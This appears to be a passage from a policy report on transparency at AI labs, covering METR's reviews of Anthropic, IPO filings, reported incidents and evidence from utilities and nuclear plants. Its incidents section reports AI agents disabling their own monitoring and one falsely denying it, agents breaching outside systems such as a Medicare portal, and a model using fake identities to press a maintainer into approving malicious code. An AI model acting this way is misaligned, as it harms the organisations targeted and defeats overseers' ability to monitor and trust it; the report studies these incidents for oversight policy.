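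In its *Risk Report* (2026) of August, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

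For this review, METR saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR did make small changes after hearing the company's comments. The internal version contained examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned that these examples existed but could not read them.

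METR had far more access for its next study, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner, people will have less and less time to test them. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

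METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index of scores from many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the result was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but was very unsure of that figure.

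Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower and concerned well-specified tasks, which have a clear measure of success. METR does not know how closely progress on these tasks matches progress on messier work.

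Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

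Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help its rivals, and a faster race would probably make everyone less careful. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and no independent party decided which were necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for allowing the investigation at all and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which the incoming majority could do in January.

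METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, an official with a classified file can sometimes refuse even to confirm that the file exists.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), adds that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

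The number two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic could therefore defend its public statement. The private version also said that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the company did not tell its readers how close the call was.

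Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's posts on backlist. Each company had to approve any disclosure of its non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the report.

All this depends on the labs' goodwill. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that an audit office with a legal right to the files would not face.

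A state-owned lab could also invite METR, but officials would decide what METR's staff could publish about anything classified. METR's president posted his full written testimony on the Hugging Face attack, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). An evaluator bound by a government nondisclosure agreement would probably have had to submit it for review first.

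### What a stock-market listing reveals

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must describe the company's business, managers, ownership, important contracts and main risks, and include audited accounts. SEC staff can ask for changes but do not vouch for the result. Like other such filings, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

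Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement for shares they bought contains a materially false or misleading statement. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and its directors and banks can be liable too unless they investigated properly. SB 53 does not give people who rely on a lab's safety framework a similar right to sue.

The duty to disclose covers only "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A safety flaw that could ruin the company meets that test, but one that would mostly harm people with no stake in it may not.

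Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November. Zinner compared how the first three versions described the pace of the company's research:

| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and it "may imminently meet" its safety threshold |
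| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The threshold is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, with automated research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting this. On 10 November it cited its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and said that its observations of existing models were not the basis. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's judgment concerns a single model and the 10 November statement is partly a forecast.

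Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who followed the company only through its safety publications would have missed the news. Securities law may have pushed Anthropic to be candid, and METR's assessment, published five days before, may have too. The company may also have just finished its analysis.

Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, but its financial disclosures were much more precise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment of 2 November disclosed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and computing commitments of $895.4 billion. Auditors check a company's accounts, but nobody has to check its forecast of how fast its models will improve.

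The filings also help show who could stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, the amendment of 17 November, states that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company that the seven co-founders set up will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders would have trouble learning this much about who controls a classified government project.

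ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's warning about "existential risk to humanity". Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes another, that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Although the filing is meant to sell shares, these warnings are weak evidence of what the company knows. Companies list every risk they can think of because warnings help protect them from later lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

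A company listed in the US must publish quarterly accounts and report certain events within days. For example, it must normally report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. This rule covers breaches of the company's own systems, so it would not obviously apply when a lab's agent breaks into someone else's. US law also does not require a listed company to publish every important fact as soon as it learns it.

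If the government bought all of a lab's shares, the lab would normally stop filing, since it would have no outside shareholders to inform. Congress can require such a lab to keep filing. In 2004 it required the Tennessee Valley Authority, which sells bonds to the public, to file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC much as a private company does. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also kept filing since the government took control of them in 2008. A lab half-owned by the government under S. 4825 would keep filing as long as the public could trade its other shares.

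### Accidents that the labs reported

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing that admission suggests that OpenAI cared about more than its reputation.

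People affected by an incident do not always hear about it promptly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the officials responsible for the portal did not have OpenAI's account of what its agent had done, so they had no reason to look for the gap it had used.

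Labs can also fail to notice their own accidents. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find the three incidents but had overlooked one set of files. They came across those files in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

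Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. This is reassuring if the scan worked, but the first search had also seemed adequate. The fourth incident came to light because an outside body had asked for files, before that body had drawn any conclusions from them.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the institute's cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, Bot Mutiny reports, the model used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then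 its standard practice, and has since stopped doing so. The disclosure is some of the better evidence that a public body will admit an embarrassing mistake in AI safety, although two organisations knew about the incident, which made it harder for either to keep quiet.

Outsiders cannot tell what a company has left off a voluntary list of incidents. If the figures in California's lawsuit are right, OpenAI told the public about only a third of the losses of control it reported to the state. Remedies are also hard to check. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

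If an American government lab's agent had broken into the Medicare portal, American officials might have told Australia sooner, since the two governments share intelligence every day. They would also have had diplomatic reasons to ask Australia to keep the break-in quiet.

### System cards and transparency scores

System cards are the most regular source of safety information, because the leading labs usually publish one with each major model. Readers can compare successive cards to see what has changed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 that research was already going at least 1.5 times as fast as before, so METR's November figure of about two should not have been a complete surprise.

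But the lab sets the standards, chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed changes to its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and to its approach to redaction. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders must first check whether the threshold has changed before they can tell whether a model has become more dangerous.

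Researchers from Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 indicators to score companies on what they publish about training data, computing power, risks, how people use their models and other matters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added new companies, so the drop in the average may overstate how much more secretive the labs became.

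OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies publish enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. IBM's models are much weaker than theirs, so it has less to lose by explaining how it makes them. The Index measures openness in general, so a company could gain points for describing its data suppliers and still publish nothing useful about whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

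### Models that only the lab uses

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public learns little from these cards about models kept for internal use. Anthropic's August risk report was a partial exception. It covered an internal model, which the company called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to disclose the model publicly.

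People who see only the released models can badly misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only public models could reasonably have concluded that AI had made one jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. That conclusion no longer fits once the internal models are on METR's chart. He puts the change in the estimated acceleration at about 1.7 to 1.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Anthropic announced its own determination within days.

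A model used only inside the company can also do harm. Staff use internal models to write code, run experiments and build the next model, so a flawed one could damage the lab's systems or distort its research unnoticed. According to Zinner, Anthropic warns investors that as Claude speeds up its work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes". Its safety policy includes a plan to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models. If the plan works, Anthropic will have an unusually complete account of what its internal models do, but outsiders will have no right to read it.

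Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

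These employees know the models better than anyone outside the companies, and the companies' replies do little to contradict them. But no outsider can check how the tests worked, how often the models got out of control or how many employees are worried. METR could investigate if the companies invited it, and a congressional committee could demand the test results in January.

Staff at the two companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from using the models, but it would also stop independent researchers from testing them, and the companies might not publish a system card. A private lab can do this only while investors and revenue from older products fund it, whereas a government could do it indefinitely.

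## Evidence from other industries on ownership, disclosure and safety

There are still too few state-owned frontier labs to compare their safety records with those of private labs. But governments own many power plants, hospitals and waterworks, which are often subject to the same safety laws as private ones. Researchers have used them to study whether regulators treat public owners as strictly as private owners. Others have studied whether organisations that must publish their failures go on to have fewer.

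### How strictly regulators treat public owners

The US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act apply to both public and private facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared the two groups' records under these laws. The study covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water suppliers, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water suppliers. The statistical models controlled for each facility's size and past violations, its state, the year, and local poverty, income and unemployment.

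| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Could chance easily explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | No |
| Serious ("high-priority") clean-air violation | 20% more likely | No |
| Drinking-water violations that affect health | 14% more | No |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | No |
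| Any punishment after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | Yes |

About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase means only roughly one more violator per hundred facilities. The gap in fines is more troubling because it suggests that a public owner can expect to pay less for the same offence.

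Konisky and Teodoro attribute both gaps to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to find the money. A regulator gains little by fining a public hospital, since taxpayers bear the cost, and cannot credibly threaten to close the US Navy for polluting. Public bodies also have political allies who can change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then granted it an exemption.

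The main rival explanation is that public facilities are harder to run. A city may have taken over a failing waterworks that no company wanted, and local poverty figures would not fully show this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the public ones still did worse, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. That is reasonable, but it also means their clean-air result may apply only to power plants and hospitals.

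The largest gap in the table, for testing and reporting violations, rests on poor data. GAO, the federal audit office, estimated in 2011 that states correctly reported only 16% of these violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, compared with 76% of health violations (cited in Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*). Konisky and Teodoro argue that states would be more likely to overlook violations by public suppliers, so the true gap could be wider, but this can't be checked without the missing records.

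Other researchers have reached different conclusions from similar data. In 2008 Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that public and private water suppliers complied about equally well, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results show several differences and broadly agree with their own. Earlier, Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, and made up two-thirds of the large facilities in serious breach of it. That share is high partly because cities own most of the big sewage plants. Davies and Probst also complained that the data were too poor for a proper comparison.

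The federal government's immunity from state penalties, which could stop California from fining a federal AI laboratory, also protects federal polluters. In 1992 it prevented Ohio from fining the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium-processing plant, though later that year Congress allowed states to fine federal agencies over hazardous waste. Federal immunity explains little of Konisky and Teodoro's result, because that result mostly concerns local bodies.

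Konisky told Indiana University, in *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), that privatisation could help but is "not the only solution", and that public agencies might comply better with stronger incentives and more assistance.

### Nuclear plants and the profit motive

Around 2001, US electricity companies sold or transferred about half of the country's commercial reactors to firms that compete to sell power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that the new owners cut corners on safety, which some policymakers had feared. She compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the other reactors over the same years, so that any nationwide trend would affect both groups.

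An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's doctoral thesis *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), estimates that after a transfer, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46%, and serious enforcement actions by 35%. Workers' total exposure to radiation fell by 25%. Such events are rare, so these estimates are imprecise, but Hausman could rule out even a moderate increase in unsafe events.

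The study is weak evidence against state ownership, because most of the sellers were investor-owned companies. The sales made an accident more costly to the owner. Before the transfers, state regulators set prices that let a utility recover its costs, and the utility could often charge customers for replacement power when a reactor stopped. A competitive firm had to bear that loss itself. Because a reactor is cheap to run once built, the new owners lost a lot of profit every day it was idle, and much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also prevents accidents.

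In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai later corrected what they considered errors in Hausman's data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. Given the dispute, Hausman's study is stronger evidence that the new owners did not reduce safety than that they improved it.

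Differences between inspectors could also affect safety records. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the US nuclear regulator tends to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised staff scores on emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. This small effect would distort Hausman's comparison only if inspection patterns changed differently at the transferred plants than at the others.

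In a summary for general readers, Hausman (2014) points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller incidents. She also thinks the improvement depended on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant, and might not occur at a plant that is about to close anyway.

A government can sometimes change managers' incentives without giving up ownership. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies, after which forced outages fell by 25%. Outages measure reliability rather than safety, but the result suggests that state-owned companies can be managed in very different ways.

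### When water suppliers had to tell their customers

In 1996 Congress required US water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of the legal limits. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to each one, while smaller suppliers could use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper. Researchers could therefore compare the two groups before and after the law took effect.

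Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that requiring larger suppliers to mail reports to customers cut those suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project puts the fall in severe health violations at 40% to 57%, but says the reports improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

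Large suppliers might have improved anyway because they have more money and staff, so the Massachusetts study accounted for size separately from the legal threshold. But it covered only one state, with too few suppliers to compare methods of disclosure, so Bennear and Olmstead joined Baker for a national study. They used a FOIA request to get federal records for 1990 to 2001 on 46,900 suppliers, about half of them publicly owned. They then matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones that only had to provide it on request.

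Publishing reduced health violations by about 0.04 per supplier per year, roughly a third of the previous average of 0.12, and the reduction lasted until the data ended in 2001. The duty to post the report to every customer had seemed very effective in Massachusetts, but here it made no clear further difference. There was a small extra reduction in one of the national models and none in another. The main effect also disappeared in one check that excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so the larger suppliers may account for much of it.

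Baker and colleagues think the improvement probably came from managers who learned from preparing the reports and improved their procedures. They doubt that angry customers caused it, because households can't switch to another water company and suppliers in richer or more Democratic counties did not respond more strongly. Their test for public pressure was crude, though, because figures for a whole county may not accurately describe the customers of one small supplier.

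Another possibility is that some suppliers learned to avoid recording violations. A separate 2009 study of Massachusetts by Bennear and others found signs of this. For larger suppliers, the rule on bacteria limited the percentage of a month's samples that could test positive, so a supplier with one bad result could take extra samples until the percentage fell below the limit. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have needed paper records from every supplier.

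Extra disinfectant kills more bacteria but leaves by-products that may cause cancer, so a water supplier could reduce a danger that customers notice quickly by increasing one that they don't. Violations of the by-product limits did not rise, but they were so rare that a small increase could have escaped notice.

### Disclosure by state-owned companies

France's disclosure rules for nuclear reactors apply to a state-owned company. EDF, which the French government has long controlled and now wholly owns, runs all of the country's nuclear power stations. Plant managers must declare safety incidents to the regulator. Each site also has a local commission that can investigate and inform the public but, according to Bizet (2017), cannot punish anyone.

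In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque used records going back to 1978 to examine what the commissions achieved. They found that local monitoring made managers considerably better at declaring incidents but had little or no direct effect on safety. Changes in reporting and changes in safety are hard to separate, because researchers mostly know about the incidents that managers chose to declare. In a 2017 draft, they note that a manager may lose pay by reporting an incident. A rise in reported incidents can therefore mean that managers have become more honest. Similarly, an AI lab that publishes a longer list of incidents than its rivals may be more honest about them.

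State ownership of French nuclear plants did not ensure that legislators saw evidence of safety problems. Pascariello's *Inspections highlight worrying safety lapses at French nuclear power plants* (2018) described documents from the nuclear regulator showing that several plants had deeply inadequate procedures for preventing explosions. Members of parliament had just published a report on nuclear safety without seeing those documents.

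Comparisons between countries suggest that state-owned companies vary widely in how much they publish. In 2012 the anti-corruption group Transparency International scored 105 of the world's largest listed companies on their anti-corruption policies, their lists of subsidiaries and their accounts for each country. Norway's Statoil came first and the Bank of China came last, although each was about two-thirds state-owned. Norway exempts Statoil, now called Equinor, from its freedom-of-information law, so the company published this information even though citizens had no legal right to demand it. Two companies are too few to show how open state-owned companies are on average, and the ranking did not cover safety. But the gap between them is evidence that state ownership alone does not determine how open a company will be.

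### From waterworks to frontier labs

Konisky and Teodoro's reasoning applies more strongly to a federal AI laboratory than to most of the facilities they studied. Local governments ran most of the public facilities, so the regulator usually belonged to a different level of government. A federal lab and its federal regulator would both answer to the president, who might want the lab's next model released quickly. But the study cannot show how much worse enforcement would be, because it included only 15 federal power plants and 49 federal hospitals.

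The nuclear results depend on accidents being expensive for the owner, because a reactor that shuts down stops earning money. AI accidents often aren't expensive for the lab, because a model that helps a criminal can remain on sale. The June order on Fable 5 showed that officials can make a lab stop selling a model, but there were no published safety rules that other labs could follow to avoid a similar order. A state-owned lab with a guaranteed budget would resemble the old price-regulated utilities, since its managers would lose little if a model were suspended.

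The disclosure results are harder to apply to AI. Water suppliers measure the same substances against the same legal limits, whereas AI labs choose many of their own tests. The transparency index for AI companies counts what they publish and doesn't measure how safe their models are. There are also far too few AI developers for a similar study. Ten average water suppliers would together have had about one health violation a year, which is too few to detect a fall of a third.

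However, AI labs could manipulate their results in similar ways. A lab could add easy questions to a safety test to lower its models' failure rate, much as a supplier could offset a bad sample with good ones. Publishing the number and type of questions would make this easier to spot.

If managers improve mainly because they have to compile a report, a classified lab might get some of the benefit from a thorough yearly report that only cleared officials read. The water evidence gives some reason to doubt this, because suppliers had reported violations to regulators for years before 1998 and improved when they also had to tell the public. But the yearly report was also new, so the study cannot separate the effect of publishing it from the effect of writing it.

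None of these studies covers a classified industry. The closest case is the US nuclear-weapons complex, built during and after the Second World War, which was state-owned, secret and largely self-regulated for decades. Davies and Probst call the Energy Department's nuclear sites the worst hazardous-waste problem in the country. Secrecy probably prolonged the contamination, but the urgency of the arms race and the nature of plutonium must have contributed too. There was no private nuclear-weapons industry, so researchers have nothing to compare the complex with.

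## Rules that could keep a state-owned lab open to scrutiny

The nuclear-weapons complex hid far too much, but some of its information did need to stay secret, and the same would be true of a state-owned AI lab. If Congress created such a lab, the founding law could specify which secrets the lab may keep and whom it must tell about everything else.

### The case for secrecy

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights needs only enough computers to run them, whereas someone who steals a nuclear warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory. Nobody can take back the copied weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that no AI company then met even the third of five security levels proposed in a RAND study. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it needs the fourth or fifth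 to stop a determined state.

Training methods are even easier to steal, because a researcher can memorize them. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb he had worked on at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. If a lab published its best methods, rival governments could get them without spying.

Safety findings can also help an enemy. For example, attackers can learn how to get past a monitor from a report on how a model did it.

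Some lawmakers already think of a government AI project mainly in terms of security. An amendment drafted in June for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) called for a study of a "centralized, highly secure" project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The study would cover the project's chain of command, staffing, location and protection against Chinese spies. The amendment also suggested rules for handling information that draw on those for nuclear secrets.

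But secrecy can make a project more reckless. Belfield argues that it contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union had far more missiles. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. Managers of a secret AI lab who heard that China was months ahead would have the same reason to hurry, and few people could question the estimate.

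### Sorting the lab's information

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others:

| Information | What disclosure would give a rival or attacker | What secrecy would take from outside researchers | Who could see it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | The chance to study its inner workings | Cleared testers, on the lab's own machines |
| Training methods | A cheaper way to build a similar model | Clues to why the model misbehaves | A few cleared specialists |
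| Dangerous-capability results | A guide to which model to steal and, in the details, help with an attack | A check on whether the model is too dangerous to release | Everyone for the conclusions, cleared testers for the details |
| Safety-test failures | A way past the safeguards, until engineers fix the flaw | Warning of flaws that other models may share | Cleared testers and affected developers at once, everyone after the fix |
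| Incidents | The weakness that the model exploited | Evidence of how often people lose control of models | Victims at once, legislators within days, everyone within weeks |
| Costs | A rough idea of the project's size | A comparison of spending on safety and on new abilities | Everyone for the totals, auditors for the details |
| Decision rules | Very little | A standard for judging a release | Everyone |

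Outsiders can learn a lot about a model without having its weights by sending it questions and studying the answers. But the lab would have to let them try to get dangerous answers, which companies normally forbid customers to do.

Cost totals are also less sensitive than they might seem. Belfield estimated that a leading data centre could need five gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. A government could not hide a site like that from foreign satellites. Publishing the share of computing power the lab uses for safety would reveal little more to a rival and would let outsiders check the lab's promises.

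Safety-test failures are the hardest results to sort into public and secret. If a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, every lab that uses it should know, including Chinese labs, because a model that escaped in Shanghai could do damage in Ohio. The American government would therefore gain something if its rivals read about the failure, whereas it rarely gains from their reading about how to make models more capable. But safety and capability research overlap, since a method that stops a model from cheating on its work may also make it more useful.

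*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends "targeted transparency" for information too sensitive to publish, in which a company tells selected outsiders how it uses its models internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies report information confidentially to the government, publish it, or both, and that third parties or government assessors check it. If the government owned the lab, a confidential report to the government would add little external scrutiny, so the report would also have to go to people who did not answer to the president.

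### Proposals for state and allied projects

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should run an AGI project, but describes how the government could make such a project safer. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system US agencies use for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

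Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by calling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people. To resume, the team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) to a board of technical experts, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

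Staff who thought the project was taking too much risk could take their objection to a panel from outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea for the panel from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The project would also have its own inspector general and a team to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each new stage.

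This design would get bad news to the top quickly, but the public would see little of it beyond redacted reports from inspectors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. They would be well qualified, but they would have to sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public debate would lose some of the few people who understand these models. She concedes that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, and that the project would then have to pause. A board that feared losing to China might accept a weak safety case rather than pause.

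Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and AI companies to a purely private project or one run by the US government alone. He ranks the partnership first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, while the US government project comes first on security and the private one on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, but his argument about information is persuasive. Allies would want evidence before they paid, so the partnership would have to write down and discuss its reasons for each decision. It would also have trouble hiding a large training run from its members. Belfield even suggests showing redacted test results to adversaries to dissuade them from attacking the project.

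His partnership would inform governments more reliably than it would the public. The US classification order presumes that national security would be damaged if information supplied in confidence by foreign governments were disclosed without authorisation. An American official might therefore withhold a British test report that the UK government would have been willing to publish. The founding agreement could prevent this by having every member consent in advance to the release of safety conclusions.

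The third proposal concerns the current review of private models under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

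The Federation considers these centres independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. That reasoning fails if the government is the developer, because the centres depend on the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as dependent on federal support and in a long-term relationship with an agency. Los Alamos, which might host a state-owned AI project, is one of these centres.

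A rival laboratory with the same owner can still find technical errors, as Livermore and Los Alamos do when they review each other's weapons work, but its managers would hesitate to embarrass the department that funds both labs. Another Federation proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), would have an independent body accredit and fund evaluators. For a state-owned lab, Congress would have to fund that body with money the lab's department could not cut.

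### What the founding law could contain

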